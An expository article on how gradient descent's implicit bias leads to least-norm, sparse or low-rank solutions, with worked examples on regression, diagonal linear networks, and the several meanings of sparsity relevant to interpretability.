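# Implicit biases of gradient descent toward sparse and low-rank solutions

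## Implicit bias and the different things that can be sparse

In machine learning, the implicit bias of a training algorithm is its tendency to reach some of the solutions that fit the training data rather than others, even when no explicit penalty favors them. Neural networks usually have far more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, so many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well. Most of these settings do poorly on new data, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains. The standard training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. Networks trained this way still often do well on new data, so something about the method must favor the better solutions.

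For several simplified models, theorists have proved which solution gradient descent finds. It is often sparse, meaning that most of its numbers are zero, or low-rank, which is the corresponding idea for matrices. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside trained networks, rely on an assumption that sounds similar: on any given input, a network's internal state combines a few meaningful parts from a large stock. Whether the theorems are a reason to believe this assumption depends on what is sparse in each case.

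### A regression with too many unknowns

The equation $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2 = 5$ has a line of solutions, including $(1,2)$, $(5,0)$, $(0,2.5)$ and $(3,1)$. The gradient of the squared error $\tfrac12(\theta_1+2\theta_2-5)^2$ is $(\theta_1+2\theta_2-5)\cdot(1,2)$, which is the current error times the fixed vector $(1,2)$. Every step of gradient descent is therefore parallel to $(1,2)$. If the parameters start at $(0,0)$, they stay on the line through the origin in that direction, which meets the line of solutions only at $(1,2)$.

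That point is also the solution closest to the origin, even though the error function doesn't penalize large coordinates. Its squared coordinates sum to 5, compared with 6.25 for $(0,2.5)$ and 25 for $(5,0)$.

The same argument works at any size. Write the equations as $A\theta = y$, where $A$ has fewer rows (data points) than columns (unknowns). The gradient $A^\top(A\theta-y)$ is a combination of the rows of $A$, so gradient descent from zero stays in the space they span. If it reaches a solution $\theta$, any other solution is $\theta+v$ with $Av=0$, which means $v$ is perpendicular to every row and so to $\theta$. By Pythagoras, $\|\theta+v\|_2^2=\|\theta\|_2^2+\|v\|_2^2$, so gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares).

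Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, prove the version for an arbitrary starting point $\theta_0$. The limit is

$$\theta_\infty = A^{\dagger}y + (I - A^{\dagger}A)\,\theta_0 ,$$

where $A^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse, turns $y$ into the least-norm solution. The second term is the part of the starting point that the data cannot see, and training leaves it exactly as it was. If the small example starts at $(2,-1)$, which contributes nothing to $\theta_1+2\theta_2$, it ends at $(3,1)$. So the general rule is that training finds the solution nearest to where it began, and "least norm" is the special case of beginning at zero.

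Their proof uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the error. Theorists like it because a smooth path is easier to analyse than a sequence of separate steps. In linear regression, gradient descent reaches the same solution as gradient flow if its steps are small enough to converge, but in other models the solutions can differ. Vardi reviews results showing that gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle stably at a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which rules out some solutions that gradient flow could reach.

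Ideally, a theorem about implicit bias identifies a function $R$ such that training ends at the solution with the smallest $R$ among all those that fit the data. For regression, $R$ is the L2 distance from the starting point. Changing the algorithm or parameterizing the same model differently can change $R$.

Sometimes no such function exists. Vardi reports that for a single neuron with the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, no function of the weights captures the bias except a trivial one that is constant away from zero. Still, if training from zero fits the data, the solution has at most twice the least possible L2 norm. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that for networks of one or two neurons on high-dimensional data, gradient descent ends very close to the least-L2-norm solution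 but not at it.

### From small to sparse

The solution $(1,2)$ is small but not sparse, since both unknowns are nonzero. Squaring penalizes one large number more than two moderate ones, so the L2 norm favours solutions that spread the total over several unknowns.

Two other measures favour sparse solutions. The L0 "norm" (not strictly a norm) counts the nonzero entries. The L1 norm adds up their absolute values: 3 for $(1,2)$, 5 for $(5,0)$ and 2.5 for $(0,2.5)$. On the example line, the sparse solution $(0,2.5)$ has the smallest L1 norm. Points of equal L2 norm form a circle, while points of equal L1 norm form a diamond with its corners on the axes. As the diamond grows, it usually first touches the line of solutions at a corner, where some coordinate is zero. Minimizing L0 directly is computationally intractable in general, but minimizing L1 is a convex problem that can be solved efficiently,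 so L1 is used as a practical substitute.

The L1 norm is only a stand-in for sparsity, though. If the data had come from $(5,0)$, minimizing L1 would still return $(0,2.5)$, which is equally sparse but wrong. Chou and colleagues give the exact condition under which L1 minimization recovers every sufficiently sparse vector. Roughly, no direction that leaves the fit to the data unchanged may have half or more of its L1 norm on a few coordinates. The example violates this condition because $(2,-1)$ is such a direction and has two thirds of its L1 norm on the first coordinate. So a bias toward small L1 norm is a bias toward sparse answers, but whether it finds the right one depends on the data.

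In plain regression, gradient flow is biased toward the solution with the smallest L2 norm. Writing each coefficient as a product of parameters and starting near zero is enough to bring it close to the L1 solution instead.

For matrices, the counterpart of sparsity is low rank. Any matrix stretches or shrinks space along a set of perpendicular directions, and the stretch factors are its singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values (their L0 norm), and the nuclear norm is their sum (their L1 norm). A low-rank matrix is sparse in its singular values, along directions that the matrix itself determines, but its entries may all be nonzero.

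### Lazy and rich training

Whether training a neural network resembles the regression above depends on how far its parameters move. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by reproducing a small experiment of Chizat and colleagues. A "student" network with 200 ReLU neurons is trained to match a "teacher" with three, on two-dimensional inputs, and the student's output is multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the student's weight vectors grow considerably and cluster around the directions of the teacher's neurons. With $\alpha = 30$, the weights hardly move, even though the error falls. When $\alpha$ is large, tiny changes in the weights produce big changes in the output, so the network can fit the data while its weights stay close to their initial values.

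Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy. In very wide networks, training is lazy if the final layer is scaled down in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ and rich if it is scaled by $1/\text{width}$.

The lazy case is the one that theory handles best. If the parameters stay near their starting values $\theta_0$, a first-order approximation describes the network well:

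$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is linear in $\theta$, so for squared error the regression argument still applies, and training ends near the solution closest to the initial parameters in L2 distance. This bias does not favour sparse features, because it spreads the change over many parameters and leaves the hidden layers computing almost the same random functions of the input as before training. People disagree about what it means for a network to learn features, but according to Simon and colleagues, they all agree that the hidden activations must at least change. Any theorem that explains learned features therefore has to be about rich training. Lazy behaviour is still relevant in practice, since Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear in this sense.

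### Five properties that go by similar names

Papers on trained networks use "sparse" and "simple" to mean at least five things. In the table below, a neuron's activation is its output on a particular input.

| Property | What one counts | Depends on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Few nonzero parameters | nonzero entries in the weight matrices | no |
| Few distinct neurons | different directions among the neurons' weight vectors | no |
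| Low-rank weights | nonzero singular values of a weight matrix | no |
| Few active neurons | neurons with a non-negligible activation | yes |
| Few active dictionary directions | directions, out of a large fixed set, needed to rebuild the activations | yes |

Engineers have long made the distinction in the last column. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) separates model sparsity, where the pattern of zeros is the same for every input, from "ephemeral" sparsity, which lasts only for the calculation of one example. *Sparsing Law* (2024) draws the same distinction for language models, since pruning a weight removes it for every input, while a neuron that is inactive on one word may fire on the next.

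A layer can have the first property in the table, sparse parameters, without having any of the next three. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has only 1,000 nonzero entries out of a million, which is about as sparse as the weights of a working layer can be. But if a ReLU layer with these weights receives an input whose coordinates are all positive, all 1,000 neurons fire. The matrix also has full rank, and the neurons' weight vectors all point in different directions.

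In the reverse case, every weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so none is zero, and each neuron has a strongly negative bias. A neuron then fires only if its weighted input exceeds a threshold $b$. For inputs of length 1, *Does Preprocessing Help Training Over-parameterized Neural Networks?* (2021) bounds the probability that a neuron fires by $e^{-b^2/2}$. With $b=3$, the bound is about 1.1 percent, but the actual probability is about 0.13 percent, so around 13 neurons in a layer of 10,000 would fire on a typical input. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias*, prove that this sparsity lasts throughout training in sufficiently wide networks.

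Their proof works because training is lazy and the weights barely move. The trained network therefore has dense weights and very sparse activations, but its neurons still point in essentially random directions. This shows that sparse activations alone don't indicate that a network has learned anything worth interpreting. The designer also imposes the sparsity in this construction by choosing the bias terms. Ordinary training can produce sparse activations without this step, so activation sparsity may itself be an implicit bias. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why it arises.

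Few distinct neurons is the least familiar of the five. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, use the word condensation for the tendency of neurons in a layer to fall into groups with similar outputs. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) gives a precise version, in which a group condenses if the largest angle between any two of its members shrinks to zero over time. In its 200-neuron example the neurons still point in widely scattered directions after the network has fitted the data, and they gather only much later. (Weight decay is an explicit penalty on the size of the weights, so this example is not a pure case of implicit bias.)

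Condensation simplifies the function without setting anything to zero. If two ReLU neurons share a direction, so that the second has weights $cw$ with $c>0$, then

$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x) + a'\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x) = (a + c\,a')\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x),$$

and one neuron can replace both. Until someone makes the replacement, though, the members of a group all fire together, so a condensed layer can be fully active.

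Only one property in the table implies another. If a layer's weight vectors lie along $k$ directions, its weight matrix has rank at most $k$. The converse is false. The student network from the previous section has two-dimensional inputs, so its first weight matrix has rank at most 2 before and after training, whether training is lazy or rich. Its rank therefore doesn't show the change from 200 scattered directions to a few clusters. Low rank also doesn't require any entries to be zero, since a matrix of all ones has rank one.

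These properties are logically independent, but they may still occur together in practice. *Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compared explicit L1 and L2 penalties on the weights of small image-recognition networks. The L1 penalty made the weights sparser, and far sparser in some layers of one network, but the sparsity of the activations mostly stayed the same.

A more recent case is less clear-cut. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) built language models in which as few as about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They separately constrained the activations, allowing one in four to be nonzero. They also found that sparser weights led to sparser activity in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, although they had not directly constrained it to be sparse. So one kind of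 sparsity can encourage another in a trained model, but here the researchers had imposed sparsity on both the weights and the activations to begin with.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers care most about the fifth property. A feature usually means a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French", and is usually modeled as a direction in activation space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation vector as a sum $h=\sum_i f_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its value on the current input. In superposition, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network meant to recover the directions from recorded activations. It learns a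 large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of only a few of them.

An input that activates few dictionary directions can still activate many neurons. Suppose a two-neuron layer, with no ReLU afterwards, represents feature 1 by the direction $(1,1)$ and feature 2 by $(1,-1)$. An input with only one feature present is fully described by a single dictionary direction, but it makes both neurons nonzero. Each neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so nothing is in superposition. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions rather than the neurons.

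The reverse implication holds trivially, because if few neurons fire on each input, the neurons' own axes already form a dictionary with few active directions. The layer with random weights and negative biases has such a dictionary, but its directions are random. Interpretability requires a sparse dictionary whose directions also correspond to something the network uses.

Representing three features in a plane shows why superposition depends on sparsity. The features are assigned unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, projecting onto the three directions gives $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. If the first two features are present together, each with value 1, the readings are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so both true values come out at half strength. The arrangement works as long as the features rarely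 occur together, which depends on the data as well as the network.

An SAE is explicitly trained to find sparse descriptions, so the sparsity of its output does not by itself show whether the underlying network tends toward sparse features.

### The open problem

Simon and colleagues list ten open directions for the theory of deep learning, the third of which is the question "Does deep learning implicitly minimize some notion of functional complexity?" They observe that a bias toward simple functions has appeared under many names, but that theorists have characterized it precisely only in highly specific settings. They leave open which measure of complexity is the right one, and their candidates are the length of the shortest program, the size of a circuit and the norm of the weights. They also ask where the minimization is exact and where it is only approximate, and whether the sparse features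 and circuits that interpretability researchers study would emerge naturally as its solution.

The regression example is a small, fully solved instance of the first part. Gradient descent there exactly minimizes a complexity, the L2 norm, and the result is not sparse at all. So a positive answer to the general question would not settle the question about features. That depends on which complexity gradient descent minimizes and which of the five properties a low value of it produces. Most of the proofs concern parameters or the function the network computes from input to output. Claims about features concern the intermediate activations on individual inputs, and two networks can compute the same function with quite different activations. There is also no agreed formal definition of a feature to use in a theorem, and Simon and colleagues list that gap as their fourth open direction.

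## Sparse predictors from diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network predicts $\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, as ordinary linear regression does, but each coefficient $\beta_i$ is a product of parameters, and gradient descent adjusts those parameters instead of the coefficient. The two models can represent exactly the same functions, but gradient descent reaches different solutions in each when more than one solution fits the data. Theorists can calculate which solution it reaches in the diagonal network.

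The easiest version to solve has $\beta_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$, which is the product $(u_i+v_i)(u_i-v_i)$. Every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at the same value $\alpha>0$, so the coefficients start at zero but the parameters do not. If every parameter started at zero, the gradient would vanish and training would never begin. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) derived the solution that gradient flow reaches in this model for every value of $\alpha$.

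### From a product to a penalty

As before, the rows of $A$ are the data points, and fitting the data means $A\beta=y$. The error is $L=\tfrac12\|A\beta-y\|_2^2$, and its gradient with respect to the coefficients is $g=A^\top(A\beta-y)$. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the parameters is

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-2u_i\,g_i,\qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt}=2v_i\,g_i .$$

Each parameter changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. Write $s_i(t)=-4\int_0^t g_i\,d\tau$ for the accumulated gradient on coordinate $i$. Then $u_i=\alpha e^{s_i/2}$ and $v_i=\alpha e^{-s_i/2}$, so

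$$\beta_i=\alpha^2\left(e^{s_i}-e^{-s_i}\right)=2\alpha^2\sinh s_i .$$

The gradient $g$ is always a combination of the rows of $A$, and therefore so is $s$. In ordinary regression the coefficients had this property, which led to the solution with the smallest L2 norm. Here the transformed coefficients $s_i=\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i/2\alpha^2)$ have it instead. Mirror descent is an algorithm that takes gradient steps on transformed coefficients and then transforms back. Gradient flow on $u$ and $v$ is the continuous version of mirror descent, since $ds/dt=-4g$.

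The last step is to find the penalty. Let $Q_\alpha$ be the function whose slope in coordinate $i$ is $\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i/2\alpha^2)$. Integrating gives

$$Q_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2 .$$

This function is convex, so its minimum over the solutions of $A\beta=y$ lies where its gradient is perpendicular to the solution set, and is therefore a combination of the rows of $A$. The endpoint of training meets this condition because the gradient of $Q_\alpha$ there is $s$. Gradient flow therefore ends at the solution with the smallest $Q_\alpha$. Woodworth and colleagues assume that training reaches zero error, which Chou and colleagues prove happens whenever a solution exists.

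For coefficients much smaller than $\alpha^2$, $q(z)\approx z^2/4$, and the penalty is proportional to the squared L2 norm. For coefficients much larger than $\alpha^2$, $q(z)$ grows like $|z|\log|z|$, and the penalty is $\log(1/\alpha^2)\,\|\beta\|_1$ plus terms that stay bounded as $\alpha$ shrinks. The solution therefore changes from the minimum-L2-norm solution to the minimum-L1-norm solution as the initialization scale $\alpha$ goes from large to near zero.

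Take a single equation, $\beta_1+2\beta_2=2$. The row is $(1,2)$, so $s=(c,2c)$ for some number $c$, and the equation fixes $c$:

$$2\alpha^2\left(\sinh c+2\sinh 2c\right)=2 .$$

| Starting value $\alpha$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

At $\alpha=0.01$ the solution has $c\approx4.6$. The second coordinate has accumulated only twice as much gradient as the first (9.2 against 4.6), but the coefficients differ by a factor of 100 because they grow exponentially with the accumulated gradient.

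### How small the starting values must be

The factor $\log(1/\alpha^2)$ in front of the L1 norm is 9.2 at $\alpha=0.01$ and only 27.6 at $\alpha=10^{-6}$, so the other terms in the penalty become negligible very slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks. The example above doesn't show this because one of its two coordinates is much more useful than the other.

With $\beta_1+1.1\beta_2=1.1$, the two one-feature solutions $(1.1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have nearly equal L1 norms. The L1 solution is still $(0,1)$, but $\alpha=0.01$ now gives about $(0.32,0.71)$. Reducing the first coefficient to 0.01 requires $\alpha$ of about $10^{-11}$. The L1 norm of $(0.32,0.71)$ is 1.03, only 3 percent above the minimum, so a theorem that bounds the L1 norm doesn't by itself guarantee a sparse vector.

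Woodworth and colleagues prove the general version of this asymmetry. A polynomially large $\alpha$ is enough to come within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the smallest L2 norm, but their guarantee for the L1 norm requires $\alpha$ to be exponentially small in $d/\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of coefficients. The L1 condition is only sufficient, but they also show that for $Q_\alpha$ to match the L1 norm on all vectors to within $\epsilon$, $\alpha$ must be as small as $d$ to a negative power of order $1/\epsilon$. They suggest this is one reason the theoretical limit has been hard to reach in experiments on related models.

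In plain regression, gradient flow finds the solution nearest to where it began, but in the space of $u$ and $v$ it generally does not. In the near-tied example with $\alpha=0.01$, the nearest parameters that fit the data give about $(0.01,0.99)$, which is far sparser than the $(0.32,0.71)$ that gradient flow finds. Woodworth and colleagues show that the nearest solution and the gradient flow solution agree at very small and very large $\alpha$. They differ in between, where the nearest solution approaches the L1 solution much faster as $\alpha$ shrinks.

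The penalty also depends on the network's width. Suppose each coefficient is a sum of $k$ products, $\beta_i=\sum_j U_{ij}V_{ij}$, with random starting weights of standard deviation $\alpha$. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the starting coefficients are only about $\alpha^2\sqrt k$. Woodworth and colleagues prove that training very wide models again minimizes $Q$, but with $\alpha^2$ replaced by $\tfrac12\alpha^2k$, a larger quantity that isn't reduced by cancellation. For $\alpha=0.01$ and $k=10{,}000$, the initial coefficients are around 0.01, but the penalty is the one for a starting value of about 0.7, which is close to L2. A wide network can therefore start with coefficients near zero and still be outside the sparse regime.

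### Why coordinates switch on one at a time

The formula describes only the endpoint of training. With a small initialization, most coefficients stay near zero for a long time, and then one rises quickly while the others stay small.

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, solved a case where the coordinates don't interact. All coefficients are positive, each is $\sigma_i=w_i^N$ with $N$ the depth, and the error is proportional to the squared distance from the targets $\sigma_i^*$. After they rescale time, gradient flow gives

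$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}=\sigma_i^{\,2-2/N}\left(\sigma_i^*-\sigma_i\right).$$

At $N=1$ the first factor is 1, and every coefficient closes the gap to its target at the same relative rate. At $N=2$ the growth rate is proportional to $\sigma_i$, so the coefficient follows an S-shaped curve and reaches half its target at about time $\log(\sigma_i^*/\sigma_0)/\sigma_i^*$, where $\sigma_0$ is the common starting value. With $\sigma_0=10^{-4}$, a coefficient with target 12 gets halfway at time 0.97. By then a coefficient with target 3 has reached only 0.002, and it gets halfway at time 3.4. If the data can be fitted after a few coefficients have risen, the rest never grow.

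Real regression problems are harder because the inputs are correlated, so one coefficient's growth changes the gradient for the rest. The mirror description still applies. Since $\beta_i=2\alpha^2\sinh s_i$, a coefficient stays negligible until $|s_i|$ reaches about $\log(1/\alpha^2)$. This threshold is the same for every coordinate, so the first to reach it is the first to enter the model. Until then, $s_i$ changes at a rate set by how strongly input $i$ correlates with the residual.

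As the initial weights shrink to zero, this becomes an exact step-by-step procedure. Pesme and Flammarion proved this for two layers in 2023, according to *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Berthier also studied this kind of dynamics in 2023. The procedure starts with all coefficients at zero. It computes each input's correlation with the remaining error, waits until an inactive coordinate has accumulated enough correlation to cross the threshold, and adds that coordinate to the active set. It then refits the active coefficients by least squares, without letting any of them change sign, and starts waiting again. If no two coordinates cross at once, the procedure stops after finitely many rounds at a solution with the smallest L1 norm. During each wait, the network stays near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes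 although the error is still above its minimum.

A coordinate can also switch off again. Suppose three inputs have data columns $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.6,0.53)$, and the targets are $(1.1,1,0)$. The third input correlates best with the targets, so it comes on first, with a coefficient of 1.26. When the first input joins, the third drops to 0.94, and when the second joins, it returns to zero, because the first two fit the data exactly. The sequence is therefore more flexible than a greedy method that keeps everything it has picked. (The singular values of a product of matrices also tend to appear in sequence.)

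### Depth and uneven starting values

In a deeper network with $D$ layers, $\beta_i=u_i^D-v_i^D$, and the growth rate of $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i^{D-1}$. Woodworth and colleagues find the same limits at every depth, L2 for large initialization and L1 for small initialization. This is a little surprising, because an explicit penalty on the squared weights of a $D$-layer model amounts to penalizing $\sum_i|\beta_i|^{2/D}$, which favors sparsity more strongly as $D$ grows.

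Depth affects how small the initialization must be. A true L1 penalty has a constant slope as a coefficient grows. At depth 2, the slope of the penalty keeps rising with the logarithm of the coefficient. From depth 3 on, it levels off at a fixed value, and the remaining gap shrinks like a power of $\alpha$. In the near-tied example, a two-layer model whose squared parameters start at $10^{-4}$ ends at $(0.32,0.71)$, while a three-layer model whose cubed parameters start at the same value ends at about $(0.04,0.96)$.

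Chou and colleagues give error bounds that show the same difference. The bounds are for nonnegative coefficients but extend to signed ones. With 100 coefficients, a smallest possible L1 norm of 1, and products that start at $10^{-6}$, the bound on the excess L1 norm is 50 percent at depth 2, about 6 percent at depth 3 and 2 percent at depth 4. The products would have to start at around $10^{-37}$ for the depth-2 bound to reach 6 percent.

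Greater depth also makes the stepwise learning more distinct. Gissin and colleagues bound how small the initialization must be for one coefficient to reach a fraction $f$ of its target before another passes a fraction $s$ of its own. For targets in the ratio 1.1 to 1, with $f=0.9$ and $s=0.1$, a depth-2 model must start below about $10^{-10}$ times the smaller target, and their bounds guarantee the effect only below about $10^{-100}$ times that target. At depth 3, the corresponding values are $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-7}$. They prove a similar exponential requirement for gradient descent with finite steps at depth 2.

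Training takes longer when the initialization scale $\alpha$ is smaller. A two-layer model takes time of order $\log(1/\alpha)$ to leave the neighbourhood of zero, and a three-layer model takes time of order $1/\alpha$. Chou and colleagues describe a partial remedy called weight normalization, which trains the length and direction of the parameter vector separately. If the length changes slowly enough relative to the direction, training behaves as if it had begun from a much smaller $\alpha$, but slowing the length too much makes the calculation numerically unstable.

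All of these results assume that every coordinate starts at the same value. If coordinate $i$ starts at $\alpha w_i$, a large-$\alpha$ network minimizes $\sum_i\beta_i^2/w_i^2$, which penalizes coordinates less if they start larger. Doubling the starting value of the first coordinate in the equation $\beta_1+2\beta_2=2$ moves the large-$\alpha$ solution from $(0.4,0.8)$ to $(1,0.5)$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the solution after the same change is about $(0.04,0.98)$. Woodworth and colleagues prove that at depth 2 the effect disappears as $\alpha$ goes to zero, for any nonzero $w_i$.

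At depth 3 and beyond it doesn't disappear. Zhao and colleagues let each layer's weight start at its own value, multiply all the starting values by a common factor, and send that factor to zero. Training then minimizes a modified L1 norm,

$$R(\beta)=\sum_i\left(t_i^+\beta_i^++t_i^-\beta_i^-\right),$$

where $\beta_i^+$ and $\beta_i^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of $\beta_i$. The prices $t_i^\pm$ measure how far the weights of coordinate $i$ have to travel to become large with that sign, given the proportions in which they start. Suppose the three weights of a coordinate start in the proportions $\sqrt2:\sqrt2:1$, all positive. The formula of Zhao and colleagues gives $t^+=\pi/4$ and $t^-=3\pi/4$, so a negative coefficient costs three times as much as a positive one, because the smallest weight must first pass through zero.

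Penalizing coordinates unequally can change which sparse solution training finds. The equation $\beta_1+2\beta_2=2$ has two solutions with one nonzero coefficient, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the second has the smaller L1 norm. In a three-layer network, tripling all the starting weights of the first coordinate divides the penalty on that coordinate by three. The total penalty for $(2,0)$ is then two thirds of that for $(0,1)$, so training finds $(2,0)$. The bias is still toward sparsity, but uneven starting weights, which ordinary random initialization produces, help determine which inputs the model uses, even when those weights are infinitely small.

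### Finite steps and noisy gradients

In practice, gradient descent takes steps of finite size $\eta$. At depth 2, one step multiplies $u_i$ by $1-2\eta g_i$ and $v_i$ by $1+2\eta g_i$. Gradient flow keeps the product $u_iv_i$ at its starting value $\alpha^2$, but a finite step multiplies it by $1-4\eta^2g_i^2$. This product sets the shape of the penalty, so each step slightly lowers the effective starting value, more so for coordinates with large gradients.

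*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) proves this observation for every depth of at least 2. Gradient descent with suitably small steps converges to exactly the point that gradient flow would reach from a slightly different starting point. The shift in the starting point is at most proportional to the largest step size. Earlier work on deep models tracked the gap between the discrete and continuous paths directly, which either required exponentially small steps or gave exponentially large error terms.

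The shift doesn't particularly help sparsity. It is largest for the coordinates that move most during training, which are usually the ones that should end up nonzero, and at depth 3 or more it increases their penalty in the L1 norm. The shift seems to matter little in practice. In experiments with 100 unknowns, 20 measurements and a target with three nonzero entries, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut varied the step size from 0.001 to 0.5. Their measure of the distance from the L1 minimum rose linearly with the step size but depended far more strongly on the initialization scale. Training also converged with steps larger than their theorem allows. The theorem does not cover very large steps, which researchers have linked to sparse activations in nonlinear networks.

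The mirror argument also applies to minibatch stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a few randomly chosen examples, because that gradient is still a combination of rows of $A$. If a model can fit all the examples exactly, the gradient noise also vanishes as the errors go to zero. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that, for any batch size, the iterates converge with probability one, again to the limit that gradient flow reaches from a shifted starting point. They prove this for nonnegative coefficients and note that the proof extends to signed ones.

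If the labels receive fresh noise at every step, the gradients never settle at zero, and the product $u_iv_i$ keeps shrinking for as long as training lasts. For a single example with $x_i=1$, label noise of standard deviation 1 and $\eta=0.01$, 100,000 steps multiply the product by about $e^{-40}$. The effective starting value therefore drifts toward zero, and the penalty moves toward a weighted L1 norm even if the network started in the L2 regime. This calculation is heuristic because the noise also keeps the coefficients fluctuating, but it explains why fresh label noise can favour sparsity while minibatch noise alone has only a bounded effect. Fixed errors in the training labels do not have this benefit, because the model fits them along with the rest of the data.

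### Classification

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss, which for an example of the positive class is $\log(1+e^{-f})$, where $f$ is the model's output. This loss approaches zero only as $f$ goes to infinity. If the model can separate the classes, the coefficients grow without bound, and only their direction can converge.

For a single positive example with inputs $(1,2)$, the two-layer solution is again $\beta_1=2\alpha^2\sinh c$ and $\beta_2=2\alpha^2\sinh 2c$, but now $c$ grows without bound. The ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2=1/(2\cosh c)$ therefore goes to zero for every starting value $\alpha$. The solution's direction tends to $(0,1)$, which has the largest margin for a given L1 norm.

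Gradient descent may take impossibly long to reach a sparse solution. When the first coefficient has fallen to 1 percent of the second, the loss is about 0.13 if $\alpha=0.01$, about $e^{-200}$ if $\alpha=0.1$, and about $e^{-20{,}000}$ if $\alpha=1$, which is far too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. In practice, training from a large initialization will stop long before the coefficients become sparse.

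Depth also plays a different role in classification than in regression. Woodworth and colleagues remark that for the logistic loss the relevant measure is the L$_{2/D}$ "norm", so deeper diagonal networks favour sparsity more strongly than L1 does. Gissin and colleagues report that coordinates also switch on one after another in their classification experiments with diagonal networks.

### When the sparse solution is the right one

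L1 minimization finds the right sparse vector under the condition given earlier, that no direction invisible to the data has half or more of its L1 norm on a few coordinates. According to Chou and colleagues, random Gaussian inputs satisfy this condition with high probability once the number of examples exceeds a constant times $s\log(ed/s)$, where $s$ is the number of nonzero coefficients and $e\approx2.718$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $s=10$, $s\log(ed/s)$ is about 79. The smallest-L2 solution would need a number of examples proportional to $d$.

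In Woodworth and colleagues' simulations of sparse regression, how small the starting value $\alpha$ must be depends on the number of examples. When that number is close to the minimum that L1 minimization needs, gradient flow finds a good predictor only if $\alpha$ is extremely small. With slightly more examples, much larger values of $\alpha$ also work.

Most data are not random in this sense. No known deterministic construction of matrices does as well; according to Chou and colleagues, the best ones need almost $s^2$ measurements. Strongly correlated inputs are a more common obstacle. If two inputs are identical in every example, changing their coefficients in the direction $(1,-1)$ leaves the predictions on the data unchanged. This direction has half of its L1 norm on each coordinate, so the condition fails. An evenly initialized network then gives the two inputs equal coefficients for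 every $\alpha$, because their accumulated gradients are always equal. Splitting the weight this way gives the same L1 norm as putting it all on one input.

The target itself may not be sparse either. When the condition holds with some room to spare, Chou and colleagues bound the L1 distance between what gradient flow finds and the true vector $\beta^*$ by a constant times

$$2\,\sigma_s(\beta^*)_1+\varepsilon ,$$

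where $\varepsilon$ goes to zero with $\alpha$, and $\sigma_s(\beta^*)_1$ is the L1 norm left over after keeping the $s$ largest entries of $\beta^*$. A few large coefficients and a tail of tiny ones do little harm. But suppose the target is the average of 100 inputs. It depends on a single direction in the input space, and a change of coordinates would give it one nonzero coefficient. In the given coordinates, the ten largest entries hold only a tenth of its L1 norm, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. The diagonal network prefers sparsity along the axes that its own wiring singles out, whereas a fully connected network has no such built-in preference among the directions of its input.

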